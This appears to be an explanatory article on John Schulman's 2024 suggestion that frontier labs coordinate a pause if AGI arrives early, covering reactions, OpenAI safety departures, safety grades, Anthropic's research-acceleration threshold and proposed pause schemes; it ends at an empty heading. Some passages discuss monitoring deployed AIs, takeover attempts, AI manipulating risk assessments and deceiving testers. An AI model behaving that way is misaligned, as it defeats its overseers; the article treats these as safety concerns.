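# John Schulman's 2024 suggestion that AI labs coordinate a pause if AGI arrives early

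## What Schulman said in May 2024

In an interview released on 15 May 2024, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman suggested that if artificial general intelligence came within two or three years, the companies training the largest AI models would probably need to agree to limit deployment and further training. When his interviewer asked what the companies would be waiting for during such a pause, he had no good answer.

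Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Training is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable, and deployment is putting a trained model to use, inside the company or for the public. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A coordinated pause is an agreement among several frontier labs to stop or limit training, deployment or both for a time. Schulman first used a milder phrase, "reasonable limits", and said "pause" only after the interviewer had used the word.

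### The speakers and the recording

Schulman joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, shortly after a doctorate at the University of California at Berkeley, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). His research there was on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He later led the work that became ChatGPT, and by the spring of 2024 he was in charge of post-training at OpenAI, a job that SiliconANGLE and NBC DFW both say he shared.

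In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word across a huge body of text from the web, which lets it imitate almost any kind of page. Post-training then narrows its behavior to that of a helpful assistant. Schulman recalled that in the early days of ChatGPT, the model would claim to have sent an email or called a car for the user. His team wrote about 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked these abilities, and the correction carried over to many other things the model could not do.

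When Schulman answered questions about AGI in the interview, he was an expert in making current models behave well but was not yet responsible for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI gave him that job only after the recording, which is why Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, called it a "day minus one" interview. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, and by September 2026 he was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company.

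The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, hosts a podcast of long conversations, many of them with people who build AI. The first item listed for an earlier episode, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, was the time left until AGI. Patel published an edited transcript of the Schulman interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, and a podcast app's listing of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) includes a rough machine transcript. The machine version is full of errors but keeps the hesitations the editor removed, and in one or two places the difference affects the meaning.

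### The plan for an early AGI

Patel estimated that models at the time could work coherently for about five minutes. Schulman expected that training them on longer projects would change this. He thought that within a year or two a model might carry out a whole coding project from high-level instructions. Patel asked what would still be missing after that. Schulman suggested taste, the handling of ambiguity, and "mundane barriers" such as a model's access to software and the physical world, but he said he could not name the main weaknesses that would keep such a model from being a fully functional colleague. Patel replied that, in that case, OpenAI should be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon. Schulman thought "that would be reasonable."

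Patel then asked what the plan would be if no further obstacles turned up and AGI arrived in the next year or so. Schulman said OpenAI "would definitely want to be careful about it" and might "slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. It would need to understand well what the system could do and was going to do, and he did not think the field was close to that: "Our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways."

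Patel pointed out that OpenAI already tested its models before releasing them, and asked what the extra care would involve. Schulman said it might mean not training the even smarter version, or training it very carefully in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside. He said it might also mean not deploying the model at scale.

Patel's next question brought up rival companies for the first time. If AGI came early because it was easier to build than anyone had thought, other companies would soon have it too. He asked what OpenAI would be waiting for while it held back, and what the others would be doing. "The game theory is a little tough to think through," Schulman said. He said that he did not expect this to happen next year, moved the scenario to two or three years out, and added, "You probably need some coordination." Unless everyone accepted some limits, he said, race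 dynamics would take over. Race dynamics are the pressures on each developer to keep going because it expects its rivals to. Schulman thought that staying ahead under such pressure "might require compromising safety."

Schulman first proposed that OpenAI slow down. Patel pointed out that a company slowing down alone may be overtaken, so Schulman suggested coordinating the slowdown among "the larger entities that are doing this kind of training."

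Patel had already asked once what the wait would be for, and he now asked, "Until what exactly?" Schulman listed things that labs could limit. Patel asked, "Limit to what end?" and Schulman admitted, "I don't have a good answer to that." He then explained why he thought an agreement was feasible. He said that building these models takes a great deal of capital and many complicated parts, that nobody was going to reproduce them at home, and that few organisations could train the largest ones. He was unsure how the labs could "maintain this equilibrium" for long, but he thought that a world that had got that far would be "in an okay position."

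Patel was not convinced, and asked why a group of coordinated labs with AGI on their servers was set up for a good outcome. In the good outcome Schulman described, the labs would deploy very capable AIs that act as extensions of people's wills, with protections against catastrophic misuse, and prosperity and faster science would follow. The two transcripts differ on the condition for deployment. In the edited one, the labs deploy if they "felt like we could solve the technical problems around alignment" well enough. The machine transcript has "had solved", which is much stricter and fits the rest of the sentence better. Neither version includes a test for whether the problems were solved.

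### Restraint by one lab, limits for all, and gradual release

Summaries of the interview tend to merge proposals that Schulman made separately. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reported that he had suggested rules across organisations, including a possible pause, and followed this with his remark about slowing down "a little bit". He made that remark in an answer about OpenAI, before Patel brought up any competitor.

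A lab can hold back a model or postpone its next training run without anyone's consent, but it gives up its lead by doing so. Limits that bind several labs avoid this, at least in theory, but each lab then has to believe that the others are keeping to them.

Schulman mentioned that the labs might limit further training, deployment, and "certain types of training that might be riskier," all under common rules. He did not choose among these, though they would have different effects. Halting only deployment would let every lab keep building stronger systems in private, while halting training would freeze capabilities but leave existing models in use. He did not say which types of training he considered riskier, but he gave a hint a little later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly, felt "very safe" to him because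 the model's only aim is to produce text that people approve of. He was less sure about training a model to carry out long sequences of actions with tools. He thought a well-specified job like coding an app was unlikely to lead to anything sinister, but an instruction like "make money" might.

Schulman preferred gradual release, in which each model is only slightly more capable than the last, to a coordinated pause. When Patel asked what evidence would show that the labs had built aligned systems and could end their pause, Schulman answered that gradual release would be safer and that he hoped to avoid a situation "where everyone has to coordinate, lock things down, and safely release things." He said a lockdown would produce a "big buildup in potential energy", because unreleased capability would accumulate and the eventual release would be a large jump. With small steps, developers can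 check at each one that safety and alignment have improved in proportion to capability, and they can slow down if things "started to look a little bit scary".

Schulman preferred gradual release to the coordinated pause, which he suggested for the case where the steps stop being small. He did not discuss whether gradual release would also need an agreement, although a lab that takes careful steps while a rival takes large ones faces the same race dynamics he had just described.

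For a sudden jump in capability he said he could not give a "generic answer" to how one would know that a system was safe to release. He did name precautions:

- Testing in simulated deployments, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), under conditions "much more likely to fail" than the real ones.
- Monitoring that would detect trouble at once, perhaps with another system watching over the deployed AIs.
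- "Defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection: a model that seems thoroughly well behaved, strong resistance to severe misuse, and monitoring on top in case both fall short.
- Many evaluations during training itself, some for misbehaviour and some for unexpected leaps in ability.

In the machine transcript, the second layer of defence also covers resistance to "any kind of take over attempt", which the edited version leaves out. These are sensible engineering measures, and a single company could adopt all of them on its own. They would make a release less dangerous, but they do not settle how much good behaviour in testing is enough, which was Patel's question. Schulman also thought there was no need for alarm yet, because it was still hard to get the models "to do anything coherent". He thought the questions would become serious if the models got really good at long tasks.

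### How soon he expected AGI

Schulman did not forecast AGI for 2025 or 2027, although the episode's full title, "Reasoning, RLHF, & Plan for 2027 AGI", and the heading over the passage in question, "Plan for AGI 2025", might suggest that he did. The year 2025 comes from Patel's hypothetical question about the following year, and Schulman rejected that date, saying "I don't think this is going to happen next year." The year 2027 is the far end of his reply that it "could be two or three years instead", or, in the machine transcript, "maybe it's like two or three years". The Decoder reported this as a belief that AGI would be possible within that time. That is defensible if the emphasis is on "possible", but it omits that Schulman was adjusting a thought experiment to make it worth discussing.

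Schulman's first answer in the passage begins "If AGI came way sooner than expected", and most of what follows depends on this condition. He described AGI in 2026 or 2027 as something that would be a surprise, and he suggested a coordinated pause for that case. He did not propose that labs stop or slow down in 2024.

Schulman came closest to a forecast at the end of the interview, when Patel asked for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his own job. He said "Maybe five years," or about 2029. A median leaves half of the probability on earlier dates, so this is consistent with taking two or three years seriously as a possibility. What his answer implies about AGI depends on the definition, which the two never settled in the interview. If AGI must be able to do the work of a leading AI researcher, his central guess for AGI can hardly have been earlier than 2029. Mowshowitz suspected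 that Schulman and others at OpenAI had something much weaker in mind, in which case AGI could come years before Schulman's job was at risk. People still use the term loosely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Schulman described a cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI and find after a month or so that it starts to feel dumb.

Five years was still a short time for a change of that size. Schulman thought an early AGI was unlikely but not far-fetched, and he had agreed that planning for it was reasonable.

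### Keeping people in charge of firms

Competitive pressure came up again about an hour into the conversation, this time among ordinary businesses. Schulman hoped people would keep making the important decisions even when AIs could run a company successfully by themselves. Patel doubted this could last. If AI speeds up everything in a firm except the human decisions, those decisions become the bottleneck, and a firm that leaves them to people would lose to one that does not, as would a country.

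Schulman answered much as he had about AGI. If firms with people in charge really were losing out, he said, "you would obviously need some kind of regulation" to forbid running a whole company without people in charge. Patel objected that someone would have to monitor every firm in every country, and asked what would happen if China declined to take part. Schulman replied that either every country or every model provider would have to agree to the rules, which he said was "definitely going to be non-trivial".

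The option of going through the model providers and Schulman's hope for a pause both depend on the fact that only a few organisations can build the largest systems. He readily turned to the law when discussing firms, but for the labs he had spoken only of an agreement among developers and had not mentioned government. He still preferred to start with the labs in 2026, when CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quoted him as wanting them to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

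He also thought the pressure on firms might be weaker than Patel feared. Companies run by AI might do better most of the time but occasionally fail in a big way, because the systems could cope badly with unusual situations. Legal liability for such failures would give owners a reason to keep people in charge. Letting AIs run firms might be acceptable if alignment were completely solved and AIs were more accountable to people than people are, but he considered that "pretty far out".

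## How the answers were read, and what they showed about preparedness

The interview drew attention because the leadership of OpenAI's alignment work changed that week. On 14 May 2024, the day before the interview came out, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research with him, resigned at almost the same time, posting only "I resigned." Schulman then took over the alignment work. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the interview a "golden opportunity" to judge Schulman's thinking.

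### The departures and the promised computing power

Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. When it announced the team, OpenAI also admitted that it had no solution for controlling such a system (Jeremy Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune, 2024).

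Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May, in a thread that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces in full. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there," he wrote. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Kahn dated the resignation to that Friday, but Leike had announced it earlier in the week.

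Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

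The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have argued in May 2024 that it had not yet broken the promise. But that would not explain why it turned down requests from a team whose total use was far below 20%. Mowshowitz did not think the promise was generous to begin with. He pointed out in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded just after Leike's thread, that the 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. He expected the company to have ten times as much within two years.

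Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources disagreed on one point. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman, while another said the problem had existed from the start. Staff had a strong reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never done so and was changing the paperwork. The silence of other former employees is therefore weak evidence of whether they agreed with Leike.

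OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups. When it announced a new safety committee at the end of May, OpenAI listed Schulman as Head of Alignment Science. Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) described the role as an expansion of his portfolio. He held it for less than three months before leaving for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus more on alignment and that he was not leaving over a lack of support for it at OpenAI. Even so, three people who had led alignment work at OpenAI left within about three months.

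### Reactions to the interview

Mowshowitz published his verdict on 21 May. He was "pleasantly surprised and impressed", particularly by Schulman's willingness to accept that he did not know things. He had never heard a good plan from anyone for AGI arriving early at several companies at once, and he thought Schulman's speculations pointed in about as good a direction as one could hope for. But he found "radically insufficient amounts of slowing down" in Schulman's reactions to the scenarios. These judgments are compatible, because slowing down "a little bit" is a step in the right direction but a very small one if AGI arrives years ahead of schedule.

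Schulman's answer to more advanced capabilities was, in effect, to do more of what already worked. Mowshowitz predicted that these methods would stop working on a system able to outsmart the people using them, and he thought Schulman had not thought enough about many of his assumptions failing at once. He said that Leike, too, had publicly argued that RLHF, which felt "very safe" to Schulman, would not solve the problem for much more capable systems. Mowshowitz also thought that Schulman, like the rest of OpenAI, assumed gradual change. But Schulman proposed the pause for the case in which AGI comes suddenly, when methods that rely on gradual change are least likely to work.

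Readers on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, were harsher. One objected to "a lot of maybes for just potentially doing the basics" and suspected that Schulman was guessing and had no real plan. In Patel's published transcript, Schulman does begin with "maybe" when he mentions not training a smarter model, and again when he mentions not deploying one at scale. The complaint is fair about sandboxing, which a careful lab would want in any case, but less fair about halting training, which is expensive and which a company might reasonably decide on only after seeing what the system could do.

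Another commenter, under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, called the interview "terrifying" and thought Schulman had not considered AGI scenarios in any depth. In this commenter's view, Schulman offered little beyond being careful and cooperating with other companies, even when Patel pushed him. Someone with more confidence in Sutskever and Leike found Schulman nervous and "caught a bit unprepared". Mowshowitz replied that he did not want to see false confidence in such a position, and that OpenAI's lack of a plan for this scenario "is not news".

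Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, described the interview to Mowshowitz before Mowshowitz had watched it. Labenz appreciated the candour but said that Schulman had no robust plan, only a hope that the leading developers would be able to work together. Mowshowitz answered that knowing you have not worked out what to do is the "second best plan", after having worked it out. He meant this as praise only if Schulman acted on it, by starting his new job with an admission that OpenAI did not know how to align an AGI or what to do with one, and then working the problem out from scratch. Schulman left the job early, so there was little time to see whether he would do this.

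Labenz also told Mowshowitz that Schulman expected AGI in two to three years, and the commenter who found the interview terrifying thought Schulman expected it in one to five. Schulman had only accepted two or three years as the date in Patel's hypothetical. A company with no plan for AGI is much more reckless if it expects AGI in two years than if it considers that unlikely. But Schulman had agreed that planning for an early AGI would be reasonable, so correcting the date weakens the criticism but doesn't refute it.

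### From Schulman's answers to OpenAI's plans

All of these readers treated the interview to some extent as evidence about OpenAI, with good reason. Schulman was a cofounder and ran the work that made the company's models usable. If OpenAI had a settled plan for an early AGI, including a condition for ending a pause, he was one of the people most likely to know it. Leike was even more likely to know, since his job was to prepare for such systems, and he thought the company was not on course. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher who had recently quit, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

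Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike only a day after his thread, but their reply is stronger evidence than the interview because it was a written statement that both signed. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that they were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases. They were willing to delay releases if necessary, but did not say what the bar was or what OpenAI would do if a rival released first. Mowshowitz complained that the statement contained nothing new, though it does show that the company's leaders left the same gap in writing that Schulman had left in his answers.

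Schulman was answering on the spot, however, and planning for AGI was not his job at the time. OpenAI had a head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and a Preparedness Framework for testing models for catastrophic risks. It had also published two texts about racing and restraint, but Schulman mentioned neither when Patel asked him for a plan.

In the older text, the OpenAI Charter of 2018, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

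The clause in OpenAI's charter commits the company to give up a race, and it is more specific about when to act than anything Schulman said. But it applies only when one trustworthy rival is ahead. It doesn't cover the case Patel asked about, in which several companies reach AGI at about the same time, perhaps with OpenAI in the lead. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and, as a competitor, OpenAI has a strong incentive to judge harshly. And because the clause tells OpenAI to help the other project finish, it might not slow the arrival of AGI.

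The other text is "Planning for AGI and beyond", which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in February 2023. He wrote that at some point it might be important for developers to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. Altman had therefore proposed something similar more than a year before Schulman did, so Schulman did not make up the idea under questioning.

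Altman's version is narrower in one way, because a limit on the growth of computing power would still let training grow each year, but more slowly. He did not say when the limit would begin, what rate would be acceptable, who would check it or what would allow the limit to be lifted. Patel's question, "Until what exactly?", has no answer in either document.

The interview is good evidence that, in May 2024, OpenAI had published no condition for ending a pause and had none that a senior figure could state. It is much weaker evidence of how the company would have behaved if AGI had arrived. The record on computing power is more informative about that, because it shows what happened when a public safety commitment competed with other uses of scarce chips.

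### Later judgments of readiness

Miles Brundage was more direct in October 2024, when he left his post as OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. Readiness had been his job, and he made his statement in writing, so it carries more weight on this question than Schulman's improvised answers. He did not mean it as an accusation and thought OpenAI's leaders would largely agree. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question. His statement describes how things stood two years ago.

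The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* in 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June from company policies, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

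The area closest to Patel's questions is existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping control of highly advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) an F. It was the weakest area across the industry. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, but its table of grades has nothing above a D+. The December 2025 edition was no more encouraging. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible.

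Reviewers who work mostly from public documents may mistake secrecy for a lack of planning. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and their grades may partly reflect this. Secrecy is a less convincing excuse for the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three answered and received a B- or better for sharing information, yet none got above a D+ for existential safety. The institute publishes the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations, and its panel includes people who have long warned about these risks, such as David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk from AI. The exact grades therefore depend on who is on the panel, but a panel would have to be far more lenient to conclude from these results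 that the companies are prepared.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Schulman had anticipated this when he said race dynamics might require compromising safety. Krueger welcomed recent moves by chief executives towards coordinating a slowdown, but said the executives were still not telling people "how unprepared they are".

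Some of the remaining gaps concern the basic question of who decides. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and assess the risks of using a model inside the company before staff use it widely. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

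## What would start a pause and what would end it

Companies can follow the same pause only if they agree on three things: the observation or test result that starts it (the trigger), the activities that stop (the scope), and what a lab must show before it resumes them (the end condition). In May 2024 Schulman gave a rough trigger (the early arrival of AGI) and several possible scopes, without choosing among them. He had no end condition at first, but then said labs could deploy once they felt able to solve alignment "well enough".

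### AGI as a trigger

AGI is a poor trigger for a pause because people do not agree on when it has arrived. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model seems like AGI until it starts to feel dumb, and he told Patel in September 2026 that it was "hard to predict how many times it's going to repeat." If the labs had agreed in 2024 to pause at AGI, they would have argued at every big release about whether it had arrived. A lab that wanted to continue could have waited a month, until users were disappointed, and then agreed with them that the model was not AGI.

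Schulman also said the excitement fades because each model catches up with people in some areas, and users then run into areas where its judgment is weaker or where it cannot check its own work well enough. Even a model that writes far more code than a person does not make that person 100 times more productive. If he is right, models may lose their weaknesses gradually, with no single moment when AGI arrives.

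At the end of the episode, Patel asked for timelines from Schulman and the other two guests, Beren Millidge of the AI developer Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten. The table gives their answers as reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese account of the conversation. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
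|---|---|---|---|
| An AI remote worker that can handle complex month-long projects with colleagues | About 1 year, but uneven across tasks | 3 years | 1 to 2 years |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| AI beats top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years, later in neglected fields | 5 to 10 years |

Someone could reasonably call either the first or the last of these milestones AGI, so a pause "at AGI" could begin in late 2027 or in 2030 by Schulman's estimates, and as late as 2036 by O'Neill's. Schulman's view of the date has changed little since 2024, when he guessed that AI would take over his job in about 2029. In 2026 he put the stricter milestone in the table's last row at 2029 or 2030.

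### Anthropic's written threshold

A lab can write down in advance what it will measure instead of using the word AGI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

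Dramatic acceleration means roughly two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

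On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

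A good reason for a trigger to count expectations is that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. A trigger based on observed results would probably start a pause too late. But forecasts can differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A rule based on Greenblatt's forecast would not have started a pause.

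METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its own estimate five days before the filing. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

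So the best outside measurement is compatible with Anthropic being well short of a doubling or well past it. The uncertainty also affected an earlier decision. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra read METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic was past the threshold by November. Cotra works at METR but was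 writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report.

Other companies would have found the threshold even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but if a pause among rivals depended on such a threshold, those rivals would need to see the evidence.

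Anthropic also revised the threshold in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a steady or slowing overall pace of progress does not count as acceleration, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes may well be honest improvements, but labs that shared a trigger could not let each member rewrite it on its own.

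Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It had planned five measures for this point:

- ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats from staff and from the models themselves;
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs do together;
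- published reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do more, including making a strong argument that no developer's models have acquired dangerous goals, but it says it cannot commit to this alone. The practical consequences were also unclear from the filing, in which Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model does.

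### Who decides that alignment is solved "well enough"

Schulman's condition for ending a pause leaves the decision to the labs. It depends on the confidence of the people who built the system, who also lose money for as long as the pause lasts. He did not mention an outside judge.

The decision cannot be purely technical either. In September 2026, according to 张, Schulman said that even if AI did all the technical work, the last job left to humans would be deciding what we want. He regards specifying the right goal as the first part of alignment, and said post-training teams are large because humans have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. If he is right, two careful labs could look at the same test results and disagree about whether alignment is good enough. Anthropic similarly writes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

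Evidence about safety is also likely to become less reliable as AI systems improve. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. A developer would then need much stronger evidence to end a pause than it needs to release a model today.

Outside reviewers can help because they do not share the company's interest in a favourable answer. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case relied on a survey about the use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic has since promised more access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside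 frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would see what the company's own risk teams see. It also proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide up their computing power. These measures would give better information to whoever decides whether work can resume, but the evaluators would not make that decision.

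More recent calls for a pause have not included a test for when to end it. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued in November 2026 for pausing until alignment and security are in a much better place. Security is a useful addition, since someone could steal a well-aligned model and misuse it. But "much better" is no easier to measure than "well enough". Christiano also thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, which would leave little time to agree on a measure.

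### Capability that builds up during a pause

Patel raised another objection to waiting, telling Schulman that "at some point the potential energy that's within this intelligence will be unleashed." If a lab is going to release the system eventually, a delay is useful only if something changes in the meantime. Schulman shared this worry, so he preferred gradual release.

A pause can work against gradual release. Assume, for illustration, that the computing power a lab can use to train a model grows 2.5-fold a year. If the lab releases a model every quarter, each takes about 1.26 times as much computing power to train as the last, because four such steps multiply to about 2.5. If the lab instead stops training for a year but keeps buying chips at the same rate, its next model can use 2.5 times as much computing power as the last. This is the kind of jump that gradual release was meant to avoid,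 and researchers would not have had the three intermediate models to study.

The lab could resume in small steps. But if it scaled up by a factor of 1.26 each quarter, it would stay a year behind what its chips allowed while the growth continued, and it would be constantly tempted to catch up. To catch up within a year, it would have to scale up by a factor of about 1.58 each quarter.

Limiting computing power would not stop all of the build-up, because researchers could still improve algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, where computing power and efficiency both triple, four quarterly steps would each be about 1.7-fold, while the first model after a year's pause could be a ninefold step. None of these numbers measures danger directly, and a 2.5-fold increase in computing power might be harmless, but a pause clearly tends to make the next step larger.

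If the labs stop only deployment, their staff can still test every intermediate model, but the public gets the accumulated changes all at once when the pause ends. If they stop training, even the staff miss the intermediate models. Limits on the growth of computing power, which Altman suggested in 2023, would reduce the jump. Limits on research into more efficient algorithms would reduce it further, but they would be much harder to check.

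A pause can still be worth a larger jump if researchers use the time to find better safety methods. Schulman called the field's understanding of existing models "rudimentary", which suggests they would have plenty to study. This suggests ending the pause when researchers achieve specific results, such as a method that reliably detects when a model is deceiving its testers. A fixed one-year pause would lead to the build-up whether or not safety research made progress.

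### A scheme from 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had published a fuller answer the year before the interview. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) they proposed a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities and works in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
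3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

A failed test is a much clearer trigger than AGI, and it can start repeated pauses, each limited to one danger. For example, if one lab's model turned out to give real help with biological weapons, all the labs could stop the work that leads to this ability and carry on with the rest. Schulman could not say what the labs would be waiting for during a pause, but Alaga and Schuett say they would wait for an analysis of the danger and a set of precautions against it.

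The 2023 paper "Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a pause, which differ mainly in who makes the developers pause. In the loosest, each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, the developers agree among themselves on the conditions for pausing. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any one model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to pause if they find any. Schulman's 2024 suggestion was closest to the second version, the agreement among developers.

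Under this scheme, work resumes at a safety threshold, but someone still has to set that threshold, and for alignment that is as hard as defining "well enough". The trigger also works only if the danger shows up in a particular model that fails a test. Anthropic's November decision instead concerned the pace of progress across many models, including some that did not exist yet. METR's work at Anthropic resembles a small part of the auditor version, but METR assessed only one company, could not publish much of its evidence and had no power to make anyone pause.

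### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

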